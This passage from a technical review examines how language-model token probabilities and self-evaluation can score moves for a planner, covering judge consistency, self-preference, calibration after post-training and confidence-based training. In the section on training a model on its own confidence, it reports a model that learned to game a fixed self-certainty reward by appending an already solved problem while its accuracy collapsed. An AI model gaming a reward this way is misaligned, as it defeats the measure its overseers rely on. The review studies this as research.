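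*Looking Inward* (2024), by contrast, supports the view that models have some self-knowledge. It reports that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts, although they failed when the behaviour involved long responses. Song, Mahowald and Hu object that this comparison did not control for how similar the models were. Even if the result holds, self-knowledge of this kind would not guarantee that a model says "Yes" to good moves and not to bad ones, which a planner needs.

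### Generator-validator consistency

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models judge their own answers consistently, whereas the experiments above use texts that researchers chose. In some tasks, the researchers asked the model for either a right or a wrong answer, because a model that always approved its own answers would otherwise look perfectly consistent. The model was consistent if it then accepted the answers it had written as right and rejected those it had written as wrong. In other tasks, it had to pick its intended answer from two options in random order. Guessing gives 50 per cent consistency in both kinds of task.

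GPT-4 was consistent 95.3 per cent of the time in trivia but only 62.0 per cent in "plan arithmetic", the task closest to planning. In that task, the model gets an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and must change one number on the left to reach a new total, for example changing 19 to 7 to get 61. GPT-4's average over five tasks was 75.8 per cent.

Agreement carried some information about correctness. In trivia, consistent answers scored 10 per cent higher than inconsistent ones. Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, on examples where its answer and verdict agreed, and this improved both on average. But they warn that a model can be consistent while making the same mistake twice, and their plan arithmetic results show that consistency and accuracy can come apart:

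| Alpaca-30B in plan arithmetic | Consistent | Answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| After one round | 82.4% | 63.1% | 96.5% |
| After two rounds | 96.9% | 62.5% | 95.2% |
| After three rounds | 97.0% | 47.5% | 96.3% |

Consistency barely changed in the third round, but the share of right answers fell by 15 points. This may be because the validation question covers only whether the sum is correct, so a model could pass it while breaking the rule that only one number may change.

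This measure covers only the answers a model gives, but a search also has to rank the less likely ones. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore correlated the two scores over a whole set of candidate answers and found disagreements in both directions. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answered that a poodle is a mammal, although "mammal" was a fairly unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". It answered that olives are not fruit, although "fruit" was its most likely completion of the sentence about olives.

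| Task | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Choosing a synonym | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Trivia | not measured | 0.19 | not measured |

The last column is the most relevant to shared mistakes. Among wrong answers, the likelier ones tended to get higher "Yes" scores, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. But the correlations were only 0.37 and 0.45, so each score could still correct many of the other's mistakes.

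RankAlign is also a training method that pushes the "Yes" scores into the same order as the generation probabilities. In the category task, it raised the overall correlation between the two from 0.76 to 0.94, but the "Yes" scores became slightly less accurate, with the validator's discrimination falling from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent. If a model has been trained to make its two scores agree, their agreement is poor evidence that its answers are right.

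### Why a right answer can have a low probability

The two scores can disagree without either being wrong. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both right, so a good judge should approve both, but a good generator will name helium far more often.

They work out how the scores of an ideally consistent agent would be related. When asked for a right answer, this agent never gives one it believes to be wrong, so the probability of an answer is

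p(asked for right) = p(valid) × chance of choosing this answer when it is valid

When asked for a wrong answer, it does the reverse:

p(asked for wrong) = (1 − p(valid)) × chance of choosing this answer when it is invalid

If the two chances of choosing the answer are equal, dividing one line by the other removes them:

p(asked for right) / p(asked for wrong) = p(valid) / (1 − p(valid))

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that each gas is a right answer, and would choose helium 30 per cent of the time and oganesson 0.1 per cent. When it is asked for a right answer, their probabilities are 0.285 and 0.00095. When it is asked for a wrong one, they are 0.015 and 0.00005. For each gas, the first probability is 19 times the second, which matches the odds of 0.95 to 0.05.

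The correction resembles Holtzman and colleagues' subtraction, but uses a request for a wrong answer as the comparison text. A planner could apply it to an unusual but correct move before checking whether the two scores disagree. The correction is only approximate, because language models are not ideal agents and have had little training in giving wrong answers on request. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues tested it on instruction-following, programming and word categories, but not on plans.

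### Judges and familiar text

Studies of models that judge chat responses provide evidence for the familiarity hypothesis. The studies use perplexity, the exponential of minus the mean log-probability per token, so low perplexity means a high intuition score per token.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had models choose between two responses that people had already compared. GPT-4's choice matched people's 94.5 per cent of the time when they had preferred GPT-4's response, but only 42.5 per cent when they had preferred the other one.

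Wataoka and colleagues then measured perplexity with six open models. Most of these models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and to about the same degree whether or not the judge had written the response. They conclude that judges prefer familiar text, and that their own text is the most familiar to them. They did not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they could not measure its perplexities.

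Later work disputes how much perplexity explains. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studies judges comparing answers in different languages, reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in perplexity, so that difference accounts for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference. The judges still favoured some languages over others when the perplexities were equal. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's own outputs with others of similar perplexity. Among the most familiar outputs, a ratio that would be 1 without self-preference was 1.48 on a programming test but only 1.03 on a medical one.

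Researchers also disagree about how much self-preference there is. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that stronger models prefer their own answers mainly because those answers are better. Uncertain judges can also look biased, since they often choose wrong answers whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four earlier papers and attributes an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

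The most recent results conflict on whether LLM judges favour their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did.

Familiarity probably influences judges somewhat, but the evidence doesn't support treating self-evaluation as just another measure of likelihood. Much of this work also concerns style, which matters less when a program words every Blocksworld move the same way.

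### Errors that survive a second look

A more direct test is to show a judge only wrong answers and see whether it accepts its own more often. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran this test on six open vision-language models, using questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that judges in general tended to accept, all six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. If a judge accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors, the lowest of these ratios means it accepts about 78 per cent of its own.

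Familiar wording does not seem to be the main cause. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0 per cent of cases, apparently because it misread the image in the same way twice. Asking a more specific question helped somewhat. The model identified a visible difference between the proposed answer and an alternative, then looked for that difference without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9 per cent of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1 per cent of the rightly accepted ones.

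*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some similar evidence for steps in mathematics. It compares solutions from three models, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. All three found Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily, so finding an error depends on how hard it is to spot as well as which model made it.

Other results favour the different-computation hypothesis. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output but caught the same kinds of error when they came from outside. On one set of school mathematics problems, their responses to outside errors contained 2.8 times as many words that signal a correction. A self-evaluation prompt similarly presents a step as something to examine rather than continue, so the model may use knowledge that it did not use while writing the step.

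*The Future of Facts* (2026) also finds that models can verify facts they cannot yet produce, but only after enough exposure to those facts in training. This may help explain why *Mind the Gap* found almost no benefit from self-judgment in trivia.

Asking the same judge again does not remove a shared mistake. Suppose a planner keeps a step only if the judge approves it three times. If every wrong step has an independent 20 per cent chance of approval each time, 0.8 per cent of wrong steps survive. If the judge instead always approves the same fifth of the wrong steps and always rejects the rest, 20 per cent survive, however often the planner asks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this problem and recommends testing a judge on the generator's own errors, because a judge that catches random errors well may still miss those.

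A second model might make different mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether a model's answer is right. The model's own perplexity had an average discrimination of 70.1 per cent, and a second model's perplexity on the same answer had 76.1 per cent. But the second model was also more accurate, and the entropy of the first model's own predictions did slightly better, at 77.4 per cent. The gain is therefore weak evidence that a different model is needed.

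### The Consensus Game

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats generating and judging as two players in a game and looks for an answer on which they agree. A coin toss decides whether the generator must give a correct or an incorrect answer, which it chooses from a fixed list. The judge sees only the answer and guesses which kind the generator was told to give. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

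The players do best when they agree on which answers count as correct, but the rules do not require those answers to be true. If asked where Barack Obama was born, they could settle on "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect and win every time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

To avoid such outcomes, Jacob and colleagues penalise both players for moving away from the language model's original probabilities. The players adjust to each other over 5,000 rounds, which takes little computation because the language model scores each answer only at the start. With their settings, the generator's response to a fixed judge approaches

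new probability ∝ original probability × exp( 5 × judge's probability of "correct" )

This has the same form as the formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty, except that the judge's score replaces the action's value. The judge adjusts to the generator in a similar way.

Suppose the generator starts with 0.6 for answer A and 0.4 for answer B, while the judge gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The weights are 0.6 × e^1.5 = 2.7 and 0.4 × e^3.5 = 13.2, so B rises from 0.4 to 0.83. If the judge had given A 0.6 and B 0.4 instead, A would have risen from 0.6 to 0.80. The method raises the probability of an answer that both the generator and the judge already score higher, whether or not it is true.

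These are the percentages of correct answers with LLaMA models from 2023. The contrast column gives the results of ranking answers by how much more likely each one is when the prompt asks for a correct answer than when it asks for an incorrect one.

| Test and model | Generator | Judge | Contrast | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science), 7B | 47.3 | 42.7 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
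| RACE High (reading), 13B | 47.9 | 55.1 | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| MMLU (many subjects), 7B | 30.4 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 39.9 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless), 13B | 60.2 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 61.1 |

On ARC Challenge, consensus beat the plain generator by 11 points, but the contrast alone beat it by 9. On RACE High, consensus scored almost 4 points higher than the contrast. It did no better than the judge alone on MMLU and scored 8 points lower than the judge on HHH, where the weaker generator pulled the result down. On GSM8K, the 13B model scored 23.0 per cent with consensus and 22.5 per cent with a plain vote over the same twenty solutions.

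### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between the two scores is stronger evidence that an action is correct when the scores are unlikely to agree on a wrong one. A likely action has better support if it also passes a specific check against the state than if the model merely calls it "good". Agreement is weaker evidence if both scores rely on the same misreading of the state, if training has forced them to match, or if the validation question leaves out part of the goal.

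These findings come mostly from grammar, question answering, chat and medical images, and nobody has shown that they hold for plans. Adding self-evaluation helped only a little in RAP's Blocksworld tests, which could mean that the two scores shared their mistakes or that self-evaluation was a weak score. Xie and colleagues' beam search is more encouraging, because it did better with both scores than with either one, which would not happen if the two scores ranked every step the same way.

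Blocksworld would allow a direct test, since a program can work out the best moves in small problems. A researcher could collect the states in which the most likely move is wrong and count how often self-evaluation also ranks a wrong move first. If the errors are independent, self-evaluation should be wrong no more often in these states than in others. A higher rate might only mean that these states are hard for both scores, but self-evaluation would still help a planner less in the states where the planner most needs it.

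## What later training does to both scores

Both scores come from a model's token probabilities. Training on text prediction pushes those probabilities towards real frequencies, but much of the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat or reasoning model does not.

### Why text prediction rewards calibration

In text prediction, the loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Suppose that in one kind of context the next word is "yellow" 60 per cent of the time and "red" otherwise. A model that always gives "yellow" 0.7 has an average loss of

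−0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 = 0.696

If an outcome occurs 60% of the time, a model gets the lowest average loss, 0.673, by giving it a probability of 0.6. Training tends to remove overconfidence because it raises the loss.

A calibrated model's probabilities match frequencies in its training text. If 60 per cent of authors move yellow, the model gives that move a probability of 0.6, whether or not it is the better move. Where the text follows questions with correct answers, the most frequent answer is also the correct one.

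### From tokens to meanings

If every token probability were exactly right, the probabilities of whole texts and of their meanings would be right too. But calibration only requires a model to be right on average over all the contexts in which it gives the same probability, so errors that cancel out for single tokens may not cancel out over whole answers.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, investigated when models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. In a calibrated model, answers with 0.7 confidence are right 70 per cent of the time.

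They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when a certain kind of adjustment can't lower its loss, such as "whenever the largest group has 70 per cent, make all its wordings a little less likely". Training should find such adjustments if they are easy to learn. But a model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, before the wording is fixed. It can do that only if it already represents how likely it is to end up answering "Paris".

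This leads to the prediction that a model trained only on text prediction should be calibrated over meanings when it can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. Part of the argument is conjecture, but the results of over 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters are largely consistent with it. Models without post-training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered trivia and mathematics questions directly, and the small ones did as well as the large ones.

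The same models were poorly calibrated in mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, because they could not predict the answer in advance. They were underconfident on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but made up a smaller share of the samples than that accuracy would justify.

For a planner, this supports scoring a move by adding up the probabilities of all its wordings, or by counting how often the model proposes it in any wording. It doesn't support treating the probability of one fixed sentence as the chance that the move is right. The prediction also suggests that calibration will be worse for the first move of a long plan than for the last, because the first takes more working out, though Nakkiran and colleagues did not test plans.

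### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options against how often those options were right. The two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident because it usually rewards the model's answer rather than the accuracy of its probability. Suppose "Yes" is right 60 per cent of the time, "No" is right otherwise, and only a right answer gets a reward of 1. A model that answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.6 and "No" otherwise gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always answers "Yes" gets 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1, and only a penalty for moving away from the original model holds it back.

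Supervised training on example answers uses the same loss as text prediction, so it should do less damage. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the original and the supervised version were better calibrated than the third, which had also been trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of better and worse responses. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised training can restore calibration that reinforcement learning has damaged. In its experiments with Qwen3-4B, further reinforcement learning raised accuracy but barely changed discrimination.

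Later training can badly damage calibration. A common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found errors above 0.3 in mathematics for every model it tested, mostly from overconfidence, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers made the overconfidence worse.

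In chat models, self-evaluation also suffers from overconfidence in the model's own answers, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies as one mechanism behind poor calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user. A planner could therefore try to reduce this overconfidence by putting the proposed step in the user's message instead of the model's own turn.

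### What a temperature can repair

The simplest repair for overconfidence is to divide the log-odds of "Yes" by a positive number T, called a temperature, chosen using steps whose correctness is known. With T = 3, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.79 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.73. Because T is positive, the division doesn't change how the score ranks steps.

A temperature can't always restore calibration either. It moves probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it, but never across it, so it can't correct a score of 0.9 for answers that are right 15 per cent of the time. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) shows how much this can matter by comparing ways to correct the confidence that GPT-5-mini states in words, here when rating an aspect of emotion in texts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome,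 which is 1 or 0.

| Repair | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.624 | 0.527 |
| Temperature | 0.351 | 0.251 |
| Platt scaling | 0.005 | 0.130 |

Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can move a probability across 0.5. It brought the calibration error almost to zero, but the Brier scores suggest that the confidence had little information left in it. Assigning 0.5 to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.25, about the same as temperature scaling achieved. If 15 per cent of the answers were right, which fits the calibration errors, assigning 0.15 to every answer would give 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.13, about the same as Platt scaling achieved. A planner could hardly use such confidence values to choose between steps, even if they are well calibrated.

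Post-training can also damage the ranking itself, for example by producing tied scores that no temperature can separate. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a test covering many subjects, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7 per cent.

Later training can also reverse a score's ranking. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems. They measured how sharply each model's probabilities concentrated on a few candidates for the first token of its answer, and how well this confidence distinguished the problems the model went on to solve from those it failed. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The original chat model scored 59.4 per cent and the version trained by reinforcement learning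 scored 32.0 per cent, so the latter's first-token confidence tended to be higher on the problems it failed. This experiment compares problems rather than moves in one state, but if training reversed a ranking of moves, adjusting the temperature could not correct it.

An otherwise harmless temperature has side effects when a planner combines two scores. In this invented example, the planner adds the intuition score to the log-odds of "Yes", first without temperature scaling and then with T = 4.

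| Move | Intuition | Log-odds of "Yes" | Sum | Log-odds ÷ 4 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| B | −2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

B has the higher self-evaluation score both times, but the sum is higher for B the first time and for A the second. Dividing a score by four is the same as giving it a quarter of the weight, so a designer who changes the temperature must choose the weights again.

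If the planner adds up probabilities instead of log-odds, the temperature can change the order of plans even when the planner uses only one of the two scores. A plan with two steps at 0.8 totals 1.60 and beats a plan with steps at 0.99 and 0.5, which totals 1.49. With T = 3 the totals become 1.23 and 1.32, and the second plan wins.

Dividing an action's whole log-probability by a temperature T preserves the intuition score's ranking of actions, but applying the temperature to each token separately may change it. Low-temperature sampling differs from power sampling in the same way, because it applies the temperature token by token rather than to the whole sequence.

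### When a model reasons before it acts

A reasoning model writes a long text before it names an action, so the action's probability depends on that text. The same is true of a verdict when the judge reasons first. Suppose six out of ten pieces of reasoning end in favor of the red block and four in favor of yellow, and the model then picks the favored block with a probability of 0.99. Averaged over all the reasoning, red has a probability of about 0.6. But a program that scores the actions after one piece of reasoning gets about 0.99 for whichever block that reasoning favored. This score measures whether the model acts on its conclusion, not whether the conclusion is right. The scores of the other moves are no better for ranking them, because they are the probabilities of contradicting what the model has just written.

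Including the reasoning in the scored text doesn't help, because the reasoning dominates the total log-probability. If the reasoning is 3,700 tokens long with an average log-probability of −0.2, making it 1 per cent longer lowers the total by about 7, which is more than the difference between most pairs of moves.

A planner could skip the reasoning and score the moves directly, but the model would then choose without the reasoning that its training relied on. The planner could also sample several pieces of reasoning and count the moves they recommend, which estimates each move's average probability. With twenty samples, the estimate for a move with a true probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11, and a move with a probability of 0.01 has about an 80% chance of not appearing at all.

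### Confidence from reasoning traces

Another approach takes its score from the reasoning itself. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method called DeepConf that does this when a model answers the same question many times. At each token it looks at the k most likely candidates and computes

confidence = −( log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k ) / k

This measure rises with the model's confidence, because when one candidate takes nearly all the probability, the others have very negative logarithms, which the minus sign makes positive. With k = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. Unlike the intuition score, the measure doesn't depend on which token the model writes.

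DeepConf averages confidence over a window of tokens, usually 2,048. A solution's score can be the average from its lowest-confidence window or from its last one. DeepConf keeps the highest-scoring solutions and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them. This table compares a plain vote over 512 solutions with a vote among the top 10% by last-window confidence. The tests are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

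| Model and test | Plain vote | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, so only the gain in the second row is more than two problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to wrong solutions with high confidence, which they call a key limitation. The reduction in tokens is more impressive. A second version stops writing a solution when its confidence falls below a threshold set by the first sixteen solutions. On AIME 2025, this version cut GPT-OSS-120B's tokens by 84.7 per cent and scored 97.9 per cent, compared with 97.1 for the full vote.

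*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) gives a less favorable explanation of the score. Mallappa sampled 8,000 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one for the same problem.

| Score | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| Shortness of the solution | 71.5% | 63.6% |
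| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 48.6% | 52.0% |

Preferring shorter solutions worked at least as well as DeepConf's score, and with the effect of length removed, the score did no better than guessing. This is partly a statistical effect, because confidence drifts up and down slowly and a longer solution has more chances to reach a low point. Within single long solutions on MATH, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74 as the text grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the same tokens' confidence values, which removes the slow drift, confidence in the lowest window fell by only 0.15.

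The result comes from one small model on fairly easy problems, where a plain vote over sixteen solutions already reached 91 or 92 per cent, so it may not carry over to the larger models that Fu and colleagues tested. It does give designers an easy check, which is to compare a confidence score with the length of the text before relying on it.

Post-training also affects how useful a model's confidence in a finished solution is. Li and colleagues compared a vote among all solutions with a vote among only the most confident tenth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four mathematics tests.

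| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Plain vote | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| Distillation | 58.5 | 53.5 |

In this kind of distillation, the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities at each token. Filtering by confidence helped only the version trained by reinforcement learning, even though that version's confidence before reasoning had been misleading. In the distilled version, confidence was informative early in the reasoning, but towards the end it was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. A confidence score validated on one model, or at one point in the reasoning, may not work on another model or at another point.

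### Training a model on its own confidence

If a model's confidence is correlated with its correctness, training it to be more confident might improve it. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* with a method called Intuitor. Its only reward is self-certainty, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token probabilities. The reward grows as the probabilities concentrate on fewer tokens, and it can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

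The study trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems and compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The last two tests involve programming, which neither model was trained on. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before | Trained on correct answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
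| CRUXEval | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

Intuitor, which trains a model on its own certainty, came close to ordinary training in mathematics and did better in programming. The model's scores were still informative after this training. Of the versions compared, the Intuitor-trained one best separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such gains can be short-lived. Most of the models they tested improved for about twenty training steps and then declined, sometimes to below where they had started. Chat models gained little even at first. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288 after twenty steps, but its correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the early gain was mostly better formatting. After forty steps, only 235 answers were correct. By then the model also used fewer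 words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction. A model that had already trained on a lot of mathematics kept improving.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the rise and the fall as sharpening. If the reward goes to the most common answer and each round of training doubles that answer's odds, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. This raises accuracy if the answer is right, but makes the model confident in an error if it is wrong. When they trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, its most likely answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases.

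They also compared five rewards on a larger set of problems, and training on each eventually made the model worse. Two of the rewards are versions of the intuition score. Rewarding the probability of the whole text produced ever shorter answers, and rewarding the mean log-probability per token produced repetition. A search for the most probable plan similarly favors short or padded plans. The decline was slowest with self-certainty and majority voting. The best settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, but training on small sets of problems avoided it.

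Later methods try to keep the gains. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) rewards an answer based on its certainty relative to other answers, and uses this feedback selectively. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards agreement between samples only to the extent that it tracks correctness, so training requires known answers.

### What this means for a model that only searches

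A planner that uses a fixed model doesn't have this feedback loop, because choosing a confident wrong move doesn't make that move more likely next time. The collapse of these training runs therefore doesn't show that the same scores fail in a search. The runs' early gains don't show that the scores rank moves well either, since much of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues saw came from better formatting.

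In an experiment closer to the planner's situation, Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on the self-certainty computed by a fixed copy of the original model. After about a hundred steps, the trained model had learned to exploit a flaw in this fixed score by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scores came from the model in training.

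A search also optimises against a fixed score, but usually much less strongly than training does, because it only selects among candidates and doesn't change how the model writes them. This trick can't work on a planner that scores a list of legal Blocksworld moves, since no move can contain a second problem. The risk is greater when a planner samples thousands of free-form steps, because some of them may score well for reasons unrelated to the goal.

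### Access to log-probabilities

Both scores require token probabilities, and providers have restricted access to them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token the model writes, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. This is enough for self-evaluation if "Yes" and "No" are both among the five. The option doesn't provide an intuition score for a move supplied by the program, because it covers only the tokens the model writes.

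OpenAI's reasoning models have mostly not returned log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for models in the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got log-probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off, but not when the output had to follow a fixed format. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns log-probabilities while Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not.

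These reports come from users, not from the providers' documentation, and they don't cover the newest models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI (2026) lists in its September changelog. A designer should test the particular model and settings before building a planner on either score.

Open-weight models avoid the problem, because whoever runs the model can read every probability. Mallappa used a single graphics card to record the twenty most likely tokens at each position. A planner could also let a closed model propose the moves and an open one score them, though the scores then reflect the open model's abilities.

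A planner that only has access to a closed model can count how often the model proposes each move, sample several verdicts, or ask for written ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites earlier work in which chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.624, so a designer should check written ratings against known outcomes too.
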